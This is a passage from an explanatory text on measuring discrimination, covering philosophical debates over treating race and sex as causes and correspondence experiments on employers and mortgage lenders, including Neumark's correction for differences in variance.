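### Causing and constituting

If a wine glass breaks, we can explain it by saying that a spoon struck it or that the glass was fragile. The spoon's blow is a cause, an event that came before the breaking. Fragility consists in the glass's molecular structure rather than in an earlier event, and citing it explains what kind of object could break from such a blow. Kohler-Hausmann calls the second kind of explanation constitutive, and she thinks that "because of race" usually introduces one.

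*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) applies the distinction to causal graphs. Suppose an analyst draws arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass, believing that Christ rose from the dead, and accepting the Pope's infallibility. The analyst could then intervene on one arrow so that all Catholics attend a synagogue on Saturdays, and in the model, "Catholic" would remain the same category with the same effects as before. Reversing the arrows doesn't help, because these beliefs and practices are what Catholicism consists of, not its causes or effects.

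They say the same of sex in the Berkeley admissions case, where analysts hold department fixed to look for the direct effect of sex on admission. They argue that this doesn't isolate sex, because part of what it means to be a man or a woman in this society is that people expect men to do mathematics.

They also argue that the supposed side effects of sex are the reason to care about its direct effect. An admissions officer might reject people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. That would be irrational and unkind, but it would not be discrimination in the sense that concerns the law, because earlobes have no bearing on how people live. If society started steering people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, earlobe type would become a category worth protecting.

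The earlobe argument is persuasive about why the law protects some traits and ignores others, but it is less damaging to an audit. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that it is easy to imagine one Catholic who skips Mass, or to tell a decision-maker about one. They object that such a case does not separate Mass from Catholicism in society at large. But an auditor who edits one résumé relies on names and universities keeping their current meanings in society. The objection has more force against the larger counterfactuals that causal models of fairness also invite, such as how Berkeley would treat women if equal numbers of men and women applied to study mathematics. The categories might well mean something else in that world.

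### The modularity problem

Constitutive relations violate modularity. A variable in a causal model is modular if someone can intervene on it without thereby intervening on the others. In the toy lender, an auditor can replace the equation for the postcode index and leave A as it was. Nobody could do this with an object's colour and its exact shade, because turning a red ball blue also replaces its shade of red with a shade of blue. A model with an arrow from colour to shade would therefore misrepresent a constitutive relation as a causal one.

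Mossé and colleagues put the critics' case against causal models of discrimination in three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person suffers direct racial discrimination only if others get better treatment and her race is the cause.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if its effects are modular.
3. Race is socially constructed, so its effects are not modular.
4. Therefore causal models cannot represent racial discrimination.

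The Howard résumé shows why the third premise is plausible. If names like Jamal and degrees from Howard are part of what gives Blackness its social meaning, race is related to them roughly as red is related to crimson. An auditor who tries to change the applicant's race to white but keep "Jamal" and "Howard" fixed also changes what those two entries convey. Yet it seems that a model of the experiment must include race and name as separate variables to explain how changing a name reveals anything about race.

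### What counterfactual fairness takes race to be

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, apply the dispute to the 2017 definition of counterfactual fairness. They argue by elimination. Sceptics about race hold that there are no races, which leaves nothing to change. Constructivists keep the category because it helps to describe and fight injustice, and Kasirzadeh and Smart think it cannot be varied separately from that purpose. The remaining view, that race is a biological attribute, would fit treating race as a variable in an equation, but they regard this view as scientifically outdated.

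Constructivism about race can be compatible with treating race as a cause. Mossé and colleagues describe a "thin" form, on which society sorts people into races by appearance and ancestry alone. Someone who holds this view can say that race is a product of history and still treat schooling and income as effects of race. The "thick" form, which also counts social position, culture or experience as part of race, does create a problem for causal models.

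Kasirzadeh and Smart also question the idea of an otherwise similar world. On the account developed by the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, "if Nora had not been Latina, she would have been admitted" is true if she is admitted in the possible worlds most like ours where she isn't Latina. But people can rank worlds by similarity in many ways. A standard puzzle is the claim that if President Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. It sounds true, yet a world where the button failed would be far more like ours than one where it worked. For Nora, one ranking might count as most similar the worlds where she has the same school record, and another those where she had the upbringing typical of a white girl in her town, and the two rankings can give opposite answers about whether she would have been admitted.

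A causal model does settle the ranking, because it specifies what to hold fixed. Kasirzadeh and Smart say at one point that counterfactual fairness keeps everything about the person constant except race. This is wrong, because the definition allows everything that race affects in the causal model to change too. But they also ask how the analyst knows what does not depend on race, and that question applies to the actual definition. They list ten matters for designers to settle openly, including what the designers take race to be, whom they consulted about it, and what they lose by turning it into a variable. For the Howard résumé, Kasirzadeh and Smart would have the auditor answer those questions before changing the name.

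### Changing what the employer perceives

James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011 that the employer should be treated as the subject of the experiment. As Kohler-Hausmann describes their view, the treatment is the race that the employer perceives. This answers the older objection that nobody can change an applicant's race, since an experimenter can change what the employer perceives. It also places the treatment at the moment of perception, so the auditor may hold constant whatever was true of the applicant before then.

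On this view, the auditor should change whatever makes the employer think the applicant is Black. Jamal earned his degree before the employer first saw the résumé, so the auditor can keep Howard University on both versions. But if the employer sees Howard and concludes that Greg is Black too, both résumés deliver the same treatment, and the auditor can learn nothing about discrimination from equal callbacks. The proposal also assumes that how the employer forms the perception makes no difference. If the employer reacts differently when a name signals race than when a university does, there is no single effect of perceived race to report.

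Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, reply that race is no easier to isolate when it is treated as something the employer perceives. They imagine a researcher in a society that believes in witches, who shows people a woman moving her lips and waving a stick, sometimes in a pointed hat and sometimes in a flat one. Her movements are identical, but the hat changes what people take the stick to be, so those shown the pointed hat see a witch casting a spell and those shown the flat one see a woman talking to herself.

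They apply this to a prosecutor who decides whether to charge someone. The usual target of such a study is

E[Y(D = b, X = x) − Y(D = w, X = x)]

where Y is the charging decision, D is the perceived race (b for Black, w for white), and X is everything else in the file, such as having no previous arrests. The formula presents D and X as separate, with X the same on both sides. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would write

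E[Y(D = b DX = bx) − Y(D = w DX = wx)]

where bx is a clean record as the record of a Black arrestee and wx is the same record as that of a white one. If the prosecutor believes that the police arrest Black people more readily, a clean record is more surprising in the first case. They leave out the comma on purpose, to show that the prosecutor perceives one whole person. In support they cite psychological experiments, including one in which people were more likely to regard a shove as violent when the man who gave it was Black.

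Their example of an arrest location also applies to the Howard résumé. If a prosecutor is told that two men were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the men are alike in where they were arrested but different in how expected that location is, because the prosecutor expects to find the Black man there and not the white one. Howard is an ordinary entry on Jamal's résumé and a surprising one on Greg's, if the employer takes Greg to be white. The employer might wonder why Greg chose Howard, or think better of him for it, so the auditor has kept the word constant but not what the employer infers from it.

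Studies have found that distinctively Black names lead people to form beliefs about an applicant's class. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that if those beliefs are part of perceiving race, a researcher who statistically removes the influence of class also removes part of the effect of race. If they are not, the researcher needs to explain why not. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suspect that many researchers decide this by asking which beliefs an employer or prosecutor may fairly act on, and then present the answer as a matter of statistics.

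Greiner and Rubin's proposal withstands some of this criticism. The auditor changed one word, and if callbacks changed on average over many random assignments, the word caused that change, even if part of the effect came from employers reading "Howard" differently. The rewritten formula is still a difference between two outcomes. But the auditor can no longer say that the two applicants were equal in everything but race, and so can't go from a gap in callbacks to a finding of discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that this inference can also fail when the gap disfavours white people. Suppose prosecutors charge white arrestees more often than Black arrestees with the same number of previous arrests. If it is fair for prosecutors to take into account the heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods, that gap is not evidence of discrimination against white people.

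### Parts of race and signals for it

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks", made up of many elements, some of which an experimenter can change and some of which nobody can. On this view, an audit changes one element and measures its effect. For the Howard résumé, one auditor can change the name and another can change the university, and each can report the effect of that change without claiming to have changed the whole of race.

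Treating race as a bundle of features matches what experimenters do, but it doesn't tell them which features belong in the bundle. If attending Howard University is one of them, it is unclear whether an employer who thinks poorly of Howard's accounting course is discriminating by race. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that no auditor would change Jamal to Tyrone, since both names suggest a Black applicant. Auditors pick names for the information they carry about race, and Weinberger thinks this makes a name a stand-in for race rather than a part of it.

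Weinberger's own account uses three variables: the category C, a signal S that reliably tracks it, and the outcome Y. An ordinary intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes. If an auditor assigned names this way, regardless of race, the names would no longer carry information about race. The auditor instead sets S to the value it would have had if C had been different, leaving the applicant's race unchanged, so that the employer interprets the signal as usual. If callbacks change, the auditor has learned about a path-specific effect of race, the one that reaches the employer through its signals.

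Weinberger compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Society decides that an original is worth more than a near-perfect copy, so the value of authenticity is a social construct. No one can turn a forgery into an original to test how authenticity affects price, but a dealer could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. That test would not show that being authentic is the same as being labelled authentic. Similarly, giving a commoner on the island a cape and a stick would not explain why Royals rank higher, but it would be a good test of whether people on the pavement treat Royals and commoners differently.

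Weinberger, the defender most critical of the Howard test, says that a name swap would not work if an employer could still infer the applicant's race from the college or neighbourhood on the résumé. The auditor must therefore change the university as well as the name, or start with a résumé whose university does not indicate race. But a university is also a qualification, so a replacement for Howard would have to be one that employers rate exactly the same apart from race, and it is hard to see how the auditor could find that out.

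Weinberger acknowledges that the method has limits. After a 2016 presidential debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, some academics restaged it with a man as Clinton and a woman as Trump, each copying the original's words and gestures. Many spectators liked the male Clinton less than the real one and asked why he smiled so much. It is unclear whether this means that Clinton's sex had not hurt her, because people read a smile differently on a man. Perhaps the actor should have smiled less and changed his voice and posture too. If there is no end to the signals that would need changing, asking how Clinton would have fared as a man becomes the same as asking how society treats male politicians. Weinberger concludes that causal tests of race or sex make good sense for a written application, but less sense as the encounter becomes richer.

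Mossé and colleagues object that Weinberger avoids the modularity problem only by changing what counts as race. The approach works only if everything that might be part of race, including the university, wealth and social standing, is treated as a signal of race rather than part of it. That leaves race as something like appearance and ancestry, which is the thin view that the critics reject. This is a fair reply on the critics' behalf, but it won't trouble anyone who already finds the thin view more plausible.

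### Race as a higher-level description

Mossé and colleagues try to reconcile the thick view with the causal model. They argue that the critics and the earlier defenders both assume, without saying so, that all the relevant variables must appear in a single model. Mossé and colleagues instead use a detailed model, which contains facts such as a person's name, education and appearance, and a coarser model, which contains race.

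The paper gives the example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. When the bird pecks at a crimson card, a detailed model attributes this to the card's being crimson, and a coarser model to its being red. Both are right. They are linked by a rule, which the paper calls an alignment, that assigns crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. The alignment is causally consistent if changing crimson to cyan in the detailed model and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then changing red to blue. When this holds, the coarser model is an abstraction of the detailed one.

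Race, on this proposal, is to names, schooling and social position as red is to its shades. Nobody can change race without changing some of the details, but nobody should expect to, any more than they should expect to turn a card blue without giving it a shade of blue. Modularity has to hold only within each model, and race and its constituents never appear in the same one. Premises 1 and 3 of the critics' argument can both stand, because the conclusion needed the extra assumption of a single model. In these terms a résumé audit relies on the equation

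P[callback | do(Race₁)] − P[callback | do(Race₂)] = P[callback | do(Résumé₁)] − P[callback | do(Résumé₂)]

where do(·) means setting something by intervention. The right-hand side is what the auditor measures. The left-hand side is the effect of race, and the two are equal only if the alignments are consistent.

The Howard case shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose an auditor finds these callback rates, which are invented:

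| | Howard | A mostly white university |
|---|---|---|
| Jamal | 6% | 9% |
| Greg | 7% | 12% |

In their simplest version, Mossé and colleagues align each résumé with the race most common among the people who could hold it. By that rule the two Howard résumés are probably both Black, and so is Jamal's from the other university. Only the last is white. The original test, which changed Jamal to Greg at Howard, therefore compared two Black applicants, and its difference of one point is no effect of race at all. The auditor would have to change the university as well, for a difference of six points. But consistency also requires that résumés aligned with the same race do equally well, and the three Black résumés have rates of 6%, 7% and 9%. Depending on which of them the auditor starts from, becoming white is worth six points, five or three. (An auditor could instead align each résumé with the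 proportions of Black and white people who might hold it, in which case the name swap at Howard raises the chance that the applicant is white, though perhaps only slightly.)

The paper allows for approximate consistency, so small discrepancies would not matter. How large they are in real hiring is an empirical question, and Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that grouping people by race may turn out not to explain much across different settings. They have shown that social construction does not by itself make causal claims about race incoherent. An auditor who wants to make such a claim still has to say which facts make up race and check that changing different facts among them has similar effects.

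Critics of this kind of two-level picture also worry that an experiment that changes parts of race might change how the parts fit together. If auditors flooded a city with applications from people called Jamal, for example, employers might revise their idea of who has that name. Mossé and colleagues answer that an alignment may depend on how common each feature is, and that a small experiment can safely ignore the change. This answer is convincing for an audit of a few thousand applications, but not for a policy that alters where a whole population lives or studies.

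The two-level picture also allows for Kohler-Hausmann's constitutive explanations. Suppose a girl called Oona may not watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child. One can ask whether she could have watched it as an adult, with an adult's relations to her parents, or whether she could have watched it if childhood had carried different rules. The parallel questions about Jamal are whether the employer would have called him had he been white, and whether the employer would have called him had being Black meant something else in America. Mossé and colleagues treat both as causal questions about discrimination and do not choose between them. An auditor could not answer the second question by editing a résumé, because being Black would mean something else only in a different society.

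### Choosing the comparison

People who agree on what race or sex is can still disagree about which comparison matters. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court considered an employer who had dismissed a man for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenting judges compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have dismissed. Both sides changed the employee's sex, but the majority held his attraction to men fixed and the dissenters held his being gay fixed, so more data about the employer would not have resolved the disagreement.

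Interviews raise the same problem. Suppose an auditor sends a man and a woman to a job interview, both in skirts and make-up, so that they differ only in sex. Kohler-Hausmann considers this test faulty because norms about dress are part of what gender is. Mossé and colleagues agree that dress is part of gender but think the test may still be worth running if the auditor wants to know whether employers treat men who defy those norms as well as women who follow them. An auditor may hold a feature fixed because the people who share it deserve equal treatment, without claiming that the feature is separate from sex or race.

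The defenders of causal tests all need a judgement of this sort. Greiner and Rubin's auditor has to pick the moment at which the employer perceives race, which determines what counts as background. Sen and Wasow's approach requires someone to decide which elements make up race. Weinberger holds qualifications fixed, explicitly assuming that an employer who acts on them isn't discriminating, although they too convey information about race. Mossé and colleagues require the compared groups to be ones whose treatment matters morally, but add that the groups need not be typical. There may be few white Howard graduates, but an auditor who thinks that they and Black Howard graduates deserve the same chances has a reason to compare them. An auditor who cares instead about the applicants employers usually see should change the university along with the name.

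Mossé and colleagues note that an auditor can find discrimination with one comparison that matters, but has to cover every comparison that matters to rule it out. For example, an audit that only changes the applicant's name from Jamal to Greg would miss the discrimination of an employer who throws away all applications from Howard, a historically Black university, because that employer treats the two names alike.

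## Field experiments on employers and lenders

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Their study was a correspondence experiment, a field experiment in which researchers send matched fictitious applications that differ in a cue such as the name. Most audits of hiring software use the same design.

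### Résumés sent to employers

Earlier researchers had sent matched pairs of live testers to job interviews, much as Ayres and Siegelman sent theirs to car dealers. Bertrand and Mullainathan list the problems with this method. Training cannot make two people identical. The testers know what the study is about, and since they don't need the job, they may behave in ways that produce the results they expect. Testers are also expensive, so a study can afford only a few pairs, and one badly matched pair can heavily influence the results.

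Bertrand and Mullainathan started from résumés that real people had posted on job sites, changed the schools and employers, and sorted them into a better and a worse group. They usually sent four résumés to each advertisement, two from each group, and randomly gave one in each pair a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates and checked them by asking people in Chicago what race each name suggested. Maurice and Jerome failed this check because many people did not identify them as Black names, although both are much more common among Black men.

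Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers 4,870 résumés between July 2001 and May 2002. Employers called back 9.65% of those with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of work experience.

The four résumés sent to each employer differed in content as well as name, because an employer who got the same résumé twice under two names would have noticed. A white applicant who beat a Black one may therefore have had the better résumé. Randomly assigning the names evens out these differences over thousands of applications, but not for any one employer. Of the 1,323 advertisements, 1,103 produced no callbacks. Employers favoured the white applicants in 111 cases and the Black applicants in 46, and some of the cases in each group must have been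 due to luck. An auditor of software can avoid differences in content by having the program score the same résumé under both names.

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 very large companies, choosing each company's jobs from different counties. Each job normally received four pairs of applications, with one Black name and one white name in each pair. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names.

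Kline and colleagues sampled up to 125 jobs per company, so they could also study each company separately. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black names, of which about one should be a false positive. The 23 included six of the eight car dealers and car-service firms in the sample.

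Employers contacted men and women equally often overall, so an audit that reported only the average across all 108 companies would have found no sex discrimination. But the gap between the sexes varied more from company to company than the racial gap did, because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

### Two figures for one gap

Later papers quote the racial gap in this experiment as either 2.1 or 1.6 percentage points. The 2.1-point figure is the researchers' main estimate of the average difference in 30-day contact rates between white and Black names, adjusted for the other résumé details, the region and the date. The unadjusted difference is 2.0 points.

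*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) uses the 1.6-point figure and describes it as the gap within employers after accounting for employer and occupation. Two numbers close to 1.6 appear in the original study, but neither fits that description. One comes from a regression that lets the effect of every résumé detail differ between Black and white applicants. In that regression, 1.6 points is the gap for a man under 40 who lists no associate degree, club or pronouns. For an otherwise identical woman, the gap is 3.0 points. The other number, 1.64, is the mean of the estimated distribution of gaps across companies, in a version that allows some companies to favour Black applicants.

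It would be odd if accounting for the employer reduced the gap that much, since nearly every job received equal numbers of Black and white applications. The gap for the experiment as a whole is 2.1.

### How the gap varies

The choice between percentage points and proportions matters more. Kline and colleagues compare their result with two experiments from the years in between, one by John Nunley and co-authors on recent college graduates and one by Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr on employers in New York and New Jersey.

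| Experiment | Gap in percentage points | Gap as a share of the Black callback rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | 3.2 | 50% |
| Nunley and co-authors | 2.6 | 17% |
| Agan and Starr | 2.4 | 23% |
| Kline and colleagues | 2.1 | 9% |

*Audits as Evidence* (2019) puts the first gap at 3.1 percentage points, using 1,112 openings that received four applications each. The four results are fairly close in percentage points, but the proportional gaps differ widely, largely because employers responded to far more applications in the later experiments. A jobseeker needs the proportional gap to work out how many extra applications to send, while the percentage-point gap is the measure to use for counting lost opportunities per thousand applications.

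The gap also varies by job. Bertrand and Mullainathan detected no difference between occupations, but their sample was small for that purpose. Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, sent 36,880 applications from invented new graduates to 9,220 advertisements in 2016 and 2017. Black men were 5.1 percentage points less likely than white men to get a callback for management jobs, but only 1.7 points less likely for office and administrative jobs. Braun and colleagues think employers can discriminate more easily when they judge applicants on "fit" than when they can check a test score or a licence. Similarly, Kline and colleagues found much smaller racial gaps at companies that made their callbacks from a few central phone numbers, possibly because such companies leave less to individual managers' discretion. Neither study assigned employers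 their hiring methods at random, so these findings are correlations.

### Tests of lenders

Researchers have run far fewer field experiments on lenders than on employers. Knowingly giving false information on a mortgage application is a federal crime in the United States, so testers generally pose as people making enquiries and stop before applying.

In *All Other Things Being Equal*, a pilot study for the Department of Housing and Urban Development, Turner, Freiberg and colleagues (2002) sent pairs of testers to lenders' offices in Los Angeles and Chicago to ask how much they could borrow and which loans would suit them. In Chicago, lenders told Black testers about fewer products than their white partners, gave them less coaching, followed up less often, and were less likely to tell them what size of loan or price of house they could afford. In Los Angeles, Black testers received less coaching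 and more encouragement to consider government-insured loans. An auditor who looked only at approvals and refusals would miss these differences, and some of these testers might never have got as far as applying.

In *Discrimination in Mortgage Lending*, Hanson, Hawley and colleagues (2016) e-mailed mortgage loan originators, who handle borrowers' first enquiries, under Black- and white-sounding names, and also varied the credit score. The share of originators who answered only the white enquirer exceeded the share who answered only the Black one by 1.8 percentage points. This net rate of discrimination removes differences that arise by chance in both directions. Originators also gave white enquirers more detail and followed up with them more often.

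A Black name reduced the chance of a reply from a loan originator by as much as a credit score 71 points lower. The effect is smaller than this comparison may suggest, because a 71-point difference in credit score only slightly changed the chance of a reply. The experiment did not measure loan approvals or interest rates.

Later studies used the same method to test other kinds of loans. In 2020 the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, an American campaign group, had pairs of testers telephone banks in Washington, D.C., about small-business loans during the pandemic. It reported that white testers fared better in 43% of the tests. This gross figure includes differences due to chance, so it isn't comparable with Hanson's net 1.8%. In Chile, Montoya, Parrado and colleagues found in *Bad Taste* (2020) that loan officers were less likely to approve requests for consumer credit from women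 than identical requests from men.

### Names and social class

Almost all of these experiments use names as "signals" of race, in Weinberger's term, but the same names may also signal class. If employers see "Lakisha" and assume the applicant comes from a poor family, some or all of the gap in callbacks may be due to perceived poverty rather than race.

To check whether employers were reacting to class, Bertrand and Mullainathan looked up the share of mothers of babies with each name who had finished high school. If class mattered, names with better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks than others in the same group. If anything, they received slightly fewer. For Aisha, the share was 77%, one of the highest among the Black names, but the callback rate was 2.2%. For Latonya, the share was 31% and the callback rate was 9.1%. None of the correlations between mothers' education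 and callbacks was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with at most nine names in each group.

Their table also shows a problem that this test cannot solve, which is that the figures for white and Black names do not overlap. The lowest for any white name is 80.7%, for Carrie, and the highest for any Black name is 77.3%, for Rasheed, so nobody can use these names to compare a Black and a white applicant of the same apparent class. The names also exaggerate the real difference. Among all girls born in Massachusetts in those years, the gap between white and Black mothers was 14 points, but among the women's names in the experiment it was 31.

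Kline and colleagues used 19 first names for each combination of race and sex, and found no detectable differences in contact rates between names within a group. They conclude that the names mainly convey race and sex. This is better evidence, but it doesn't rule out an effect of class. If employers assume that anyone with a distinctively Black name grew up poor, those names will all do equally badly, partly because of class.

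Auditors who use names to signal race have difficulty removing the class signal by choosing Black names that suggest an educated family. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (2017), the sociologist Michael Gaddis asked people what race they associated with a large set of names, and compared the answers with the education of the mothers who chose those names. People were less likely to perceive names that highly educated Black mothers often give their children, such as Jalen and Nia, as Black than names more common among less educated mothers, such as DaShawn and Tanisha. An auditor who replaces DaShawn with Jalen to remove the class signal therefore weakens the race signal as well. If the gap in callbacks shrinks, the employers may have been reacting to class all along, or they may not have realised that Jalen was Black.

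Rajeev Darolia and co-authors sent employers about 9,000 résumés and found little sign of racial discrimination. They signalled that applicants were Black mainly through surnames such as Washington and Jefferson, paired with first names that many white people have. The employers may not have discriminated, but it seems at least as likely that many of them did not notice that the names were meant to indicate race.

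A better design would test beforehand what people infer from each name, and include white names that suggest a poor background and Black names that suggest a comfortable one. The auditor could then compare names that people place in the same class and recognise equally well. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection to statistically removing the influence of class would also apply to this matching. Audits of language models reuse these names, so they have the same problem.

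Whether an employer is reacting to race or to class matters less in law. An employer who rates an applicant named Lakisha lower because he thinks Black women tend to be poor is still treating her worse because of her race. Class is a defence only if he would treat a white applicant the same way when her name equally suggested poverty, and Bertrand and Mullainathan's list contains no such name.

Bertrand and Mullainathan also considered two explanations that do not involve hostility to Black applicants. Employers might be aiming for a fixed share of Black interviewees and have more Black applicants than they need. If so, Black applicants should do relatively well in management, where few of them apply. Or employers might assume that a well-qualified Black applicant will get better offers elsewhere, in which case the gap should shrink in better jobs. Bertrand and Mullainathan found no sign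 of either pattern, and the larger gap that Braun and colleagues found in management makes both explanations less plausible.

### When one group seems more varied

James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a different objection in the early 1990s, which applies even if names convey only race and the résumés are perfectly matched.

A résumé shows only part of what an employer cares about. Suppose that it shows quality q, that the applicant also has hidden quality u, and that the employer wants people for whom q + u exceeds a bar b. Hidden quality averages zero in both groups and follows a bell curve, but the employer believes that it has a larger spread (standard deviation, σ) in one group than in the other. The chance that an applicant clears the bar is then

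Pr(q + u > b) = Φ((q − b) / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the employer calls back applicants in proportion to this chance, the callback rates are as follows.

| Quality shown on the résumé | Spread of 1 | Spread of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 below the bar | 6.7% | 22.7% |
| At the bar | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 above the bar | 93.3% | 77.3% |

An employer may believe that two groups are equally good on average but that qualities not shown on a résumé vary more in one of them. If the résumé is below his standard, only applicants with unusually good hidden qualities meet the standard overall, and the more varied group has more of them. If the résumé is above his standard, only applicants with unusually bad hidden qualities fail, and the more varied group has more of those too. The same employer therefore appears to favour the more varied group in an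 audit that uses weak résumés and the other group in an audit that uses strong ones.

The effect can also hide a real penalty. Suppose the employer in the top row docks everyone in the more varied group 1.5 units because of their race. Their chance becomes Φ(−3/2), which is 6.7%, the same as the other group's. The auditor would find no gap and might report that this employer treats everyone alike.

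Real callback rates are well under 50%, so in this model the typical résumé falls below the bar for a callback. The published gaps therefore understate the penalty against Black applicants if employers think Black applicants vary more than white applicants. If employers think the reverse, the gaps overstate the penalty, and there may be none at all. Résumé experiments cannot measure how much employers think each group varies.

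This objection does not excuse the employer, because treating two applicants differently based on beliefs about how much applicants of each race vary is still treating them differently by race. The objection is much more serious for anyone who wants to extend a result to better or worse applicants than the audit used, or who takes the absence of a gap to mean that the employer does not discriminate. An auditor who tests software on résumés that are all of the same quality runs a similar risk.

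### Neumark's correction

David Neumark proposed a solution in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012). It requires résumés that vary in some quality x that employers care about. Let β be how much x matters, γ the penalty for being Black, and σ the spread of hidden quality among Black applicants, with the spread among white applicants set to 1. Then

Pr(callback | white) = Φ(βx − b)

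Pr(callback | Black) = Φ((βx − b − γ) / σ)

Improving the résumé by one unit moves a white applicant β standard deviations closer to the employer's threshold and a Black applicant β/σ standard deviations closer. Dividing β by β/σ gives σ, and researchers can then use σ to calculate the penalty γ.

Bertrand and Mullainathan used a third of their résumés to learn which features attracted callbacks, then split the rest into a stronger and a weaker half. Résumés with white-sounding names had callback rates of 7.18% in the weaker half and 13.60% in the stronger half. For résumés with Black-sounding names, the rates were 5.37% and 8.60%.

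1. Convert each rate into a distance from the bar. White applicants are at −1.46 and −1.10, and Black applicants at −1.61 and −1.37.
2. Compare the improvements. A stronger résumé moved white applicants by 0.364 and Black applicants by 0.244, so σ is 0.364/0.244, or about 1.49.
3. Multiply the Black distances by 1.49 to put them on the white scale. They become −2.40 and −2.04.
4. Subtract. The penalty is 0.94 for both halves.

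Without the correction, the penalty would have appeared to be 0.15 for the weaker half and 0.27 for the stronger half. By this estimate, employers were far more prejudiced than they appeared from the raw gap, because the apparent variation among Black applicants hid some of the prejudice. In his own analysis of the individual résumés, Neumark also found stronger evidence of discrimination after the correction.

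But the answer is uncertain, because with about 1,600 Black résumés in the calculation, the improvement of 0.244 could plausibly be anything from about 0.06 to 0.43. At the top of that range, σ falls to 0.85 and the penalty disappears. Neumark and Judith Rich later applied the correction to other published experiments that had varied the quality of their applicants. The housing findings held up, but about half of the hiring estimates shrank to nearly nothing, lost statistical significance or changed sign.

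The method also assumes that hidden quality follows a bell curve or some other known shape and, more importantly, that at least one résumé feature is worth the same to employers whichever group the applicant belongs to. These assumptions are hard to check. An auditor who varied several features can test whether they all imply the same σ, but if employers discount all Black applicants' credentials by the same fraction, the features will pass this test and the correction will still be wrong.

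Credentials may not count equally for Black and white applicants. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that busy employers may stop reading when they reach a Black name. Better experience further down the page would then do little to help a Black applicant, and anyone using Neumark's method would mistake this inattention for a wide spread of hidden quality. Braun and colleagues added credentials to their résumés at random and found that the benefit depended on the job. In jobs with more structured screening, a client-facing internship narrowed the gap between white men and everyone else by 4.1 points, and programming and data skills narrowed it by 3.7. In jobs that leave more to judgement, neither narrowed the gap. This could reflect a difference in the spread of hidden quality between kinds of job, but it is at least as plausible that employers give a Black applicant's credentials more weight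 in some jobs than in others.

An auditor planning a new experiment should vary the quality of the résumés widely, both to allow the correction and to see directly whether the gap changes sign as applicant quality rises.

### Beyond the first reply

A well-run correspondence experiment measures how a cue changed the average response at one stage, for the applications and employers in the sample. In these studies, that stage was the first contact for employers and the first enquiry for mortgage lenders.

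Discrimination can be worse at later stages of hiring. *Evidence from Field Experiments in Hiring Shows Substantial Additional Racial Discrimination after the Callback* (Quillian, Lee and Oliver, 2020) pooled experiments that had followed applicants as far as a job offer, which in practice means experiments with live testers. Applicants from the majority group received 53% more callbacks than comparable minority applicants, but 145% more job offers. A résumé experiment would have detected only the difference in callbacks. Kline and colleagues similarly note that the companies with centralised callbacks may only have postponed discrimination to a later stage.

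Experimenters also decide where to apply, and real jobseekers don't apply in the same places. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered newspaper advertisements, which left out jobs that people find through friends. Kline and colleagues sent about as many applications to the companies that discriminated most as to those that discriminated least. If Black workers knew which companies to avoid, they would lose fewer opportunities than the average gap implies. Kline and colleagues doubt that workers know this, and suspect that the names of the 23 companies would surprise both the public and the companies. On the other hand, an employer's callback rate leaves out people who don't apply because they expect to be refused.

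Randomly assigning names to résumés deliberately makes Black and white applicants equally qualified on paper, which real applicants may not be. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, 72% of each group had a college degree, so the callback rates could not measure the disparate impact of requiring a degree for a job that does not need one.

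## Records of real decisions and the tests the law applies

A lender's files show what happened to real applicants, along with their incomes and addresses. But race wasn't randomly assigned among those applicants, so an auditor who wants to compare similar applicants of different races has to adjust for their other differences afterwards, usually with a regression.

### A regression on loan files

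The standard version fits this equation to the files:

Approved = α + δA + βX + error

"Approved" is 1 if the applicant got the loan and 0 if not. A is 1 for Black applicants and 0 for white ones. X stands for the controls, the features the auditor wants to hold fixed, such as income and credit score. After the auditor fits α, δ and β to the data, δ is the gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants with the same controls.

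Take an invented lender with 2,000 applicants whose incomes and credit scores are all about the same, so that only race and postcode vary.

| Postcode | White applicants | Approved | Black applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 800 | 640 (80%) | 300 | 240 (80%) |
| South | 200 | 100 (50%) | 700 | 350 (50%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 740 (74%) | 1,000 | 590 (59%) |

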